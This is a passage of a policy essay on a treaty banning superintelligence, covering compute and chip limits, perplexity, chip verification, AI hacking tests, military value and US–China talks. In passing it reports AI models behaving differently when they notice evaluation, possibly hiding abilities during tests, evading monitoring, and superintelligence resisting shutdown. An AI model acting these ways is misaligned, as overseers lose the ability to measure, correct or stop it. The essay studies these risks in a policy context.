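They may not know immediately afterwards either. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" from coming models. He admits he doesn't know what they will be and his company may not be testing for them. He also expects models to become more aware that someone is evaluating them. A model that notices a test may behave differently during it, so the results could understate what it can do.

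The word "superintelligence" has also become less clear. In September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). A treaty banning superintelligence would have to define the term differently from how American agencies now use it.

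Scher and colleagues avoid most of this problem by relying little on the definition of superintelligence. Under their draft, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence. Nobody has to prove what the AI could do or what its developers intended, whereas proving intent is the main difficulty in enforcing the laser protocol.

### Counting operations and chips

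The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model and to the number of chips in one place. The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Over 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² FLOP and those limits | – | Allowed with prior approval, approved methods and monitoring |
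| Training below 10²² FLOP | – | Unrestricted |
| Keeping chips together or in a network | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared sites that inspectors can monitor |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the checks | No number | Banned |

The numerical limits are about as clear as the tonnage limits of 1922, and developers can estimate how many operations a training run will take before they start it. The limits are also low. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. One of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Washington treaty required navies to scrap ships that were over its limits, but nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has released it for public download. The draft therefore leaves the old models in use and restricts how much anyone can improve them.

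The rule on research sets no numerical threshold and is the vaguest part of the draft. Scher and colleagues want to stop work on more capable general AI while still allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They concede that the rule might have to be fairly broad within AI. Many techniques help with both general and narrow AI, so scientists would often have to ask whether their work was allowed.

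Scher and colleagues chose the chip limit to fit the training limits. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, a format that trades some accuracy for speed. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the commentary assumes that they achieve half of this. The time that 16 of them would need to reach the banned level is then

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

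They would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, in about a week. The same calculation for larger groups of chips, assuming they work just as efficiently, gives:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. But a large data centre could exceed the training limit in just over a day, and monthly inspections might come too late. The treaty therefore depends on finding the chips and watching them all the time.

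### What a fixed number permits later

Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall to a third each year. If that continued, then after *t* years a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be as capable as one trained with 3ᵗ × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. The number of unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same rate to give the same protection.

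| Years after the treaty starts | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth in the original methods | Chip limit that gives the same protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.07 |

With mid-2025 methods as the starting point, a legal model could roughly match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. After three years, the chip limit would have to fall below a single H100. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

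The table makes progress look smoother than it is. The same 2024 study estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at once. The average may also be out of date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI ability has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That index measures ability, not efficiency, so its figures can't go straight into the table, but they suggest that a factor of three may now be too low.

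Finke (2026) concludes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on computing power will not pause AI development, even if it is below what developers commonly use. Scher and colleagues agree, which is why they also want to restrict research. Past progress came from thousands of people working openly with as many chips as they could buy. Progress would presumably slow if most of them had to stop, but nobody knows by how much.

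The technical body could also lower the limits. It could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The Washington treaty's 35,000-ton limit on battleships could remain effective for years without changing, but a FLOP limit would have to keep falling, and either government could block each reduction.

The draft also limits training much more than use. A developer could let an old model work longer on a problem, or give it better instructions, without training it further. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because they think existing models are safe enough to leave in use. They wrote in late 2025 that the plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that delay could make it less effective. Limits on use would be more intrusive, and would become necessary if someone trained a model that was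 dangerous to run.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's leaders suggested a different measure in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the first of two main training stages, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. It does not measure the effect of the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well at tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

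Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens in the test and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower loss and perplexity are better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

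*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI gives GPT-3.5 a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects the next big changes between 0.68 and 0.7.

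Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November. They want limits that loosen as safety methods improve, not a ban. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

A limit on perplexity solves part of the problem with counting operations. When a developer finds a better way to pretrain a model, perplexity falls and the model gets closer to the limit, even if the number of chips stays the same. Developers can also measure perplexity during training and stop before they reach the limit.

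Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his own company's losses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises them:

- Loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
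- A developer can make the loss look worse without making the model much weaker, at almost no cost.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend.

OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed almost all of that progress.

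The parties would also need to agree on how to measure the limit, just as the delegates in Washington had to agree on the definition of a ton. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Davidmanheim explains that this makes each token easier to predict, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that they could easily adjust for this.

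Agreeing on the test may be harder. OpenAI measures its models on a collection of its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). A rival could not repeat the measurement without seeing that code. If OpenAI used a public text instead, developers could train on it and spoil the test. A trusted third party might keep a secret test for everyone, but it would need access to each company's unreleased models.

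| Yardstick | When developers know the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Before training | The same number produces better models each year |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Ignores reinforcement learning |
| Tested ability | After training | Tests may miss what the model can do |

Kaplan suggests also tracking a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear but harder for a rival to verify. Finke describes the same trade-off in deciding when states should relax a limit, where the conditions that best reflect the danger usually leave the most room for argument. A treaty could use the number of computing operations to decide which training runs need inspectors, and the model's abilities to decide what happens next, but the second decision would again have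 no clear threshold.

### Who would have to agree

Only the United States and China matter at the frontier for now. Finke assumes, based on a 2026 estimate, that the best American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

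Judging by the earlier cases, two is a promising number of parties. Most frontier developers are private companies, but governments can bind them by law, as the United States did with its chemical industry in 1998 after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The draft gives the United States and China most of the control. At least at first, only they would sit on the council that runs the treaty, and each could veto its decisions. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run between 10²² FLOP and the banned level, wherever it took place, so either government could stop a French company from training a modest model. France might reasonably object. Scher and colleagues think nearly all states would join once they understood the danger, and their draft would let the council admit other powerful states.

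States that refused to join would have trouble getting chips, because members could not sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines without special permission. This might work because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory. China is building its own supply chain, but it would be a founding member, so the same limits would bind it. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty with China, but it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues propose something similar for chips.

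The number of possessors may not stay small. If the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year, states with fewer chips will come within reach of the frontier, and export controls will have to stop ever smaller shipments. The treaty would also be vulnerable to holdouts. The landmine ban could survive without China, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Members would therefore have to support, or at least not obstruct, measures against an outsider that tried to build one. These would start with diplomacy and sanctions and might go as far as disrupting the project.

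A member that left could also be dangerous, because the draft lets countries keep their chips. Scher and colleagues admit that a government might then break out quickly. In Coe and Vaynman's game, even perfect detection can be inadequate if a breakout is fast enough. If countries gave up their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft keeps the chips because they have many harmless uses, and it would be even harder to get countries to accept a treaty that destroyed them.

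Finke thinks states will insist on a right to leave, since their views of AI may change quickly. He recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far, so that members can leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building. But the same clause would let a member with plenty of chips give notice and start training four months later. Members would also have to decide when the ban should end. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed sets exact conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. He suggests a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set those conditions.

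### Finding the chips and watching them

Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to find its groups of more than 16 chips, move them to declared sites and give the technical body a list. It would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would watch new chips from the factory to the data centre.

Big data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of space and power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. To find smaller ones, governments would need sales records, police work and people willing to report them, and other countries would have to trust that those governments were really looking. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect keeping track of chips to be more reliable than searching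 for secret buildings, because inspectors can start from the supply chain.

Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. Running an existing model is legal and training a large new one is not, but both use the same hardware. Scher and Thiergart discuss several ways to tell them apart:

- Operators could keep a record of all the work their chips do, and inspectors could run part of it again to see whether the record was true. The operator would then show that too few hours were left over for a banned training run. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they account for plutonium.
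- Operators could limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. A model needs little bandwidth to send text to its users, whereas chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data.
- A secure processor attached to each chip could check its work without revealing the details.

Most of these methods are not ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority needed years of research, although one kind of secure processor might take less than two years to design and test. By late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on building such controls into chips, and still expected good ones to take two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site. If the inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

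Checking the ban on research would rely more on people than on machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they want to ban. Inspectors could interview them, and whistleblower programmes could protect those who came forward. Defectors from Iraq and the Soviet Union were useful informants, but informants may come forward late. Another difficulty is that AI researchers can do some of their work with a laptop and a few chips.

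Several things could weaken all of these checks. Better methods would let developers do more with chips nobody monitors, and a training run could be spread over many sites. Some chips might be missing from the first count. A new kind of AI might not need specialised chips. According to the draft, the treaty would then need changing and might become much harder to enforce.

### What inspectors would see

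An AI data centre contains much information that a rival would want, including a company's training methods, its customers' data and sometimes the work of an army or intelligence agency. The transparency–security trade-off depends on how much of this an inspector has to see.

Inspecting a site that only runs existing models may reveal fairly little. Inspectors could count chips, measure electricity and check the connections without reading any code. This weakens Vaynman and Volpe's case for putting AI in the dead zone, because under a limit on all large training runs, inspectors would not have to sort military models from civilian ones. Good technical checks could limit what inspectors see in data centres, as the X-ray scanner did at the Soviet missile factory. But most of the checks that reveal least still need years of work.

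Training runs that need approval are a bigger problem, because the developer would have to show the technical body all of its training code and data. Inspectors could not take away storage devices, and the technical body would log who looked at what, but inspectors could still remember what they read. The technical body would also share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments. The United States would have more to lose from this than China would, because American companies' lead depends partly on their methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead and might leak sensitive information.

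They suggest that sensitive sites could use more automatic monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. Some arrangement like this is probably necessary, because neither government will let the other's officials freely inspect a building that handles military intelligence. But it would weaken checks at the sites where a state could most easily hide a secret project, and it would give a government that wanted to cheat a reason to call more of its sites sensitive. Inspectors in Iraq faced the same difficulty with Saddam Hussein's palaces. The draft's answer is to switch off any chips that nobody can verify, which an army would find hard to accept if it had come to depend on them.

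The list of sites could be sensitive too. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in declared places partly because other countries could then disable them more easily if a member broke the treaty, so a defence ministry would see the list as a list of targets. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to refuse the survey of its uranium under the Baruch Plan. Satellites and news reports already reveal the largest data centres, so the list would mostly add smaller and military sites, which governments have the most reason to leave out.

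## A ban on superintelligence: military value and stigma

Before accepting inspections like these, a government would ask how much military value it was giving up. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so governments have to judge its value by weaker AI systems and by what developers expect next. On that evidence, most would probably expect it to be extremely valuable. The main reason to doubt its value is that the state that built it might not be able to control it.

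### Breaking into networks

Hacking provides the clearest recent evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had put deliberate weaknesses in its earlier test networks for the models to find, but it put none in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

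| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to get through its simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

In some ways the Zero Energy test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public can do with these models, but an army with its own copy could do the same.

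Real attacks have changed less. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen to match. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then saw a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, though none exploited a new kind of weakness (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). A week later the agency responded to the Zero Energy results with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

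David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders cannot use it as freely. If he is right, a government that gave up better AI could not count on its defences to protect it from a rival that cheated.

### Breaking codes

Armies and spies have long wanted to read other countries' messages. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they might with enough computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced that they independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though they see no immediate threat.

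The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States, asked the companies to pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who say all three paused, but VandeHei says it is unclear whether they all complied. The agency is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see any significant finding first.

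These requests suggest that the US government already sees some AI research as a matter of national security. It fears, among other things, that China could steal the results. Seeing the results first would also let the NSA exploit a weakness before anyone fixed it. But the agency also has defensive reasons for wanting to know about weaknesses, and it has publicly urged companies to upgrade their encryption.

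The pause also shows that the American government can slow its leading AI companies on a narrow subject, apparently without a new law. VandeHei adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several unreleased models. A government that joined a ban would need this kind of power over its own companies.

But China has promised nothing in return for the pause on cryptography, and the disadvantages of acting alone soon appeared. One of the sources complained that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. A mutual pause would address the first complaint, but it would address Soghoian's only if every country able to do the research joined.

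### AI in the armed forces

Armies are already using AI to choose targets and to steer drones whose radio links have failed. The preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) treats the drone war in Ukraine as proof that competition overwhelms attempts at control. Both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, and Ukraine expected to make 4.5 million in 2025.

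The example proves less than Dasdan claims. Most of those drones had human pilots, and no treaty limited them, so neither side broke a promise by building more. The example does show how quickly an army at war will adopt a cheap weapon that works, which is a reason to agree on limits before a war.

This evidence also applies imperfectly to superintelligence. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would leave existing models in use, so a member could keep its current hacking and targeting systems and would give up only what better AI could add. Each additional nuclear warhead added less value as arsenals grew, which made caps acceptable. AI may not follow that pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than half the time and money of the model before it, and governments may reasonably expect the next improvement to be worth at least as much as the last.

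### The case that general AI is less of a weapon than it looks

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that advanced AI will arrive as a "wonder weapon". In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) classes artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks) as an information technology, like electricity or the first digital computers. Such a technology has a military effect only once someone connects it to something else, such as a fighter jet, a pipeline or a water plant.

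Connecting advanced AI to military systems takes time and can go wrong. Operators may trust the AI too much, and an advanced model may hide its abilities during tests, so an army cannot be sure what the model can do. Rivals can also develop countermeasures, as armies in Ukraine did when they used optical fibre to control drones despite jamming. Dumbacher also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that AGI cannot replace nuclear weapons. A country that fell behind in AI might still deter an invasion with its nuclear arsenal.

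If Dumbacher is right, a ban would cost states less than the talk of wonder weapons implies. But she also finds that states have barely limited this kind of technology:

| Technology | Military use | International controls she lists |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Cyberattacks | UN expert reports and confidence-building measures |
| Radio spectrum | Jamming and interception | Spectrum rules and the International Telecommunication Union |
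| Automation | Precision-guided weapons and missile defence | None |

She compares these with aviation, chemistry, biology, spaceflight and nuclear fission, all of which have produced binding agreements. She argues that they differ because arms control has relied on tests, quantities or uses that others can see, whereas information technology operates out of sight. Its harms are also less tangible, so leaders feel less urgency. She concludes that information technologies have had informal controls at best.

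That is slightly too strong, because the international radio regulations are a binding treaty, though they largely exempt military radio. Three technologies are also a small sample. States never seriously tried to ban automation, so its lack of controls is little evidence of whether they could have. Verifying a ban on superintelligence would also involve counting chips and data centres, which outsiders can see much more easily than software.

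Dumbacher's point about integration is strongest for tanks and aircraft and weakest for hacking, because an enemy's power stations and banks are already connected to networks and an attacker can reach them without building a new weapon. Superintelligence might also shorten the delay in integration by designing the equipment and planning how to use it. Her argument therefore gives governments some reason to expect slower military effects from the AI of the next few years, but less reason to expect them from AI that is better than people at engineering.

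### A weapon its owner cannot control

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes the main argument against assuming that superintelligence has military value. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he points out that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. He thinks superintelligence could do all three, and that no government would be able to control it. It would then threaten the country that built it as much as the enemy, so no state would have an interest in anyone building it.

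Chemical and biological weapons could also harm the attacker's own side, which lowered their military value. An army could survive a mistake with these weapons, but Browne fears that nobody would survive one with superintelligence.

Browne compares this with the first nuclear test in 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely unlikely. AI scientists have no such calculation, and many of the most prominent ones warn that the danger is real. This is a good reason for caution, but governments cannot infer from it how large the danger is. A government that puts the probability at 1 per cent and one that puts it at 50 per cent could both accept everything Browne writes about nuclear weapons and still choose differently.

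Dasdan adds two reasons for a state to doubt that racing would bring it a lasting advantage, even if it could control the AI. No state knows in advance that it will win the race, and a winner might soon lose its lead to theft or independent discovery. He points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to the best American models in early 2025 with far less computing power.

### A worked example

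To illustrate the effect of this danger, suppose two states each decide whether to build superintelligence. If only one builds it and keeps control, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both build it, each gets 5. If neither does, each gets 6, because neither spends resources on a race. But if either state builds it, there is a probability *q* of a catastrophe that leaves both with −100.

A state that builds alone can therefore expect (1 − *q*) × 10 − 100*q*, which is 10 − 110*q*. The other outcomes follow in the same way:

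| | The other state abstains | The other state builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstain** | 6 | −100*q* |
| **Build** | 10 − 110*q* | 5 − 105*q* |

If the other state abstains, building is better only when 10 − 110*q* is more than 6, which means *q* must be below 4/110, or about 3.6 per cent. If the other state builds, building too is always better, by 5 × (1 − *q*), because the danger of catastrophe is the same either way and building gives the state a chance of winning.

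When *q* is below 3.6 per cent, each state prefers to build regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. A treaty therefore needs enforcement. At a *q* of 1 per cent, for example, building alone is worth 8.9, so the expected punishment must exceed 2.9 to make abstaining worthwhile. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the punishment must exceed 5.8.

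Above 3.6 per cent, a state wants to abstain as long as it expects the other to abstain too. What it needs is reassurance. The confidence it needs is 5(1 − *q*) / (1 + 105*q*), which falls quickly as the danger grows:

| Probability of catastrophe | Value of building alone | How likely the other must be to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | Certainty is not enough |
| 5% | 4.5 | 76% |
| 10% | −1 | 39% |
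| 20% | −12 | 18% |

When the danger is small, inspectors have to catch cheats so that others can punish them, but when it is large, they mostly have to show each government that the other has not started building superintelligence.

The 3.6 per cent threshold depends on invented payoffs. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, it would be about 0.4 per cent. But the kind of treaty a government needs depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, and the two governments have to share that belief. If one puts the danger at 1 per cent, it will build regardless. The other might put it at 10 per cent and prefer that nobody build, but it will build too once it knows its rival will.

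The example also assumes that a second project adds no danger. If instead each project has its own independent chance *q* of causing a catastrophe, the total danger when both states build is 2*q* − *q*². Once *q* is above 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent, a state does better to abstain than to join a race, even if it is certain to be beaten. A government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's may conclude the opposite, that joining makes the world safer because the careful side might finish first, and both governments can believe this at once.

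Dasdan does not clearly separate these situations. He argues that every actor does best to speed up regardless of what the others do, and also that winning the race has a negative expected value even for the winner. In the example, the first claim holds only if *q* is below 3.6 per cent, and the second only if *q* is above 9.1 per cent. If winning has a negative expected value, a state has no reason to build while the other abstains, and mutual restraint can hold. Dasdan is more convincing when he concedes that governments may discount the risk or believe they can control the AI.

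### Whether superintelligence carries a stigma

Browne's argument appeals mostly to self-interest. Stigma, by contrast, does political damage to a government that has a weapon, even if that government thinks the weapon is safe and useful. This would matter most for a government that thought the danger was low.

Campaigners have started to build a stigma around superintelligence. In October 2025 the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent people, including Browne, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely and the public consents. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also wants a prohibition. Browne suggests that Britain ban superintelligence development at home first and then gather a coalition. Britain would give something up by doing this, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters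 in London, but Google could move the research abroad.

The public seems sympathetic. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the October statement, published a poll of 2,000 American adults the same month. About 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The institute is a campaigning organisation and commissioned the poll itself, and people may answer differently when the alternative is letting China build it first. But the opponents of gas and landmines also began with broad sympathy, and it took them years of work to turn it into pressure on governments.

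Those campaigners could point to victims, but superintelligence has none. If its critics are right, the first accident may be too destructive for anyone to learn from it. Campaigners against blinding lasers had the same difficulty, so they pointed to soldiers blinded by gas instead. Accidents with weaker AI might serve the same purpose, but none has yet had a comparable effect on governments.

Prestige works against stigma. Dasdan notes that countries and companies gain status by leading in AI, so restraint can look like weakness. According to the White House, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence". President Trump uses the term as a compliment, which makes it harder for campaigners to stigmatise.

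A ban on superintelligence would also have to stigmatize building it, because by the time anyone used it the ban would have failed. That kind of stigma has been weak in the past; with nuclear weapons, stigma has restrained use much more than possession.

### What the American and Chinese governments have said

The September agreement came from a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, as well as a channel for communicating about incidents. The announcement did not make clear what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other.

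The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes Trump's account of the talks and China's. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) covers a further claim by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Some of these commitments exist in writing and others do not:

| Commitment | Who announced it | Form |
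|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | White House | Written fact sheet, September |
| A channel for AI incidents | White House | Written fact sheet, September |
| Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump | Spoken, without details, November |
| AI should stay "always under human control" | China | Its own account of the November talks |
| Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Bessent | Spoken, November; in no written statement released after the talks |

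None of this limits what either country may build. Even the September fact sheet is one government's summary of a meeting, which is much weaker than a text both sides have signed.

The Chinese phrase about human control comes closest to the argument for a ban, since critics of superintelligence say nobody could control it. But a government that expects to control its own superintelligence can endorse the phrase and keep building. Neither China nor the United States has said publicly how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is to beat China, which suggests he worries more about losing the race than about the United States building an AI it cannot control.

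The dialogue could still be useful. If both governments privately think the danger is high, each mainly needs to learn that the other agrees, and officials may learn this by meeting regularly. If either government thinks the danger is low, more talks will not be enough unless they change its mind.

### The scorecard

Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and rates AI the worst on all of them. Most of the dimensions overlap with the five conditions or with the question of substitutes, but the ratings do not always match:

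| Condition or other factor | A ban on superintelligence | Dasdan's closest dimension | His rating for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Poor, unless leaders expect to lose control | Strategic value; economic and military convergence | Extreme, in both areas |
| Bright line | Poor for superintelligence itself, fairly good for chips and training runs | Dual use | Civilian and military uses inseparable |
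| Few possessors | Good for now, with two at the frontier, but likely to worsen | Entry barriers | Low |
| Verifiability | Mixed: large data centres are visible, research is not | Verification | Unobservable |
| Stigma | Weak | Reputational costs | Low, with prestige instead |
| Substitutes | Partial | Substitutes | None |
| Time to agree | Short | Time scale | Years of warning instead of decades |

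Dasdan's case is weaker than eight out of eight suggests, because strategic value, dual use and convergence all rest largely on the same fact, that AI is useful to both armies and businesses. That fact is important, but he counts it three times. He also argues that stopping military AI means stopping economic AI, which he calls suicidal for a country's productivity. A ban that leaves existing models in use would harm productivity far less, though businesses would still lose any benefits better AI might have brought.

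He is too pessimistic about verifying a ban on superintelligence. Software is hard to inspect, but the largest data centres are easy to find. He also overstates how easy the older weapons were to observe. He rates chemical and biological weapons as observable because they need facilities, yet the Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme until a scientist defected. A ban on superintelligence would probably be harder to verify than limits on missile silos but easier than a ban on biological weapons.

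Dasdan calls the entry barriers to frontier AI low because a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which many countries could afford. Only two countries are at the frontier so far, though he is probably right that the barriers are falling.

His rating for substitutes is harder to dispute. Existing AI can find targets and break into networks, and nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, so a state that gave up superintelligence would not be defenceless. These are good substitutes for some of what a government might want from superintelligence, but not for the decisive lead its supporters expect. A government that believes in that lead and thinks it can control the result will see no substitute, as Stalin saw none for the atomic bomb in 1946.

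Dasdan's remaining dimension, time, corresponds to neither the five conditions nor the question of substitutes. Dasdan counts 26 years between the start of nuclear development and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and 68 between the Geneva Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States can move faster. They settled the battleship treaty in three months and banned blinding lasers before any army had used one in battle. But the naval powers could already count each other's ships, and the laser ban needed little verification. For AI, most of the technical checks that reveal the fewest secrets still need years of work.
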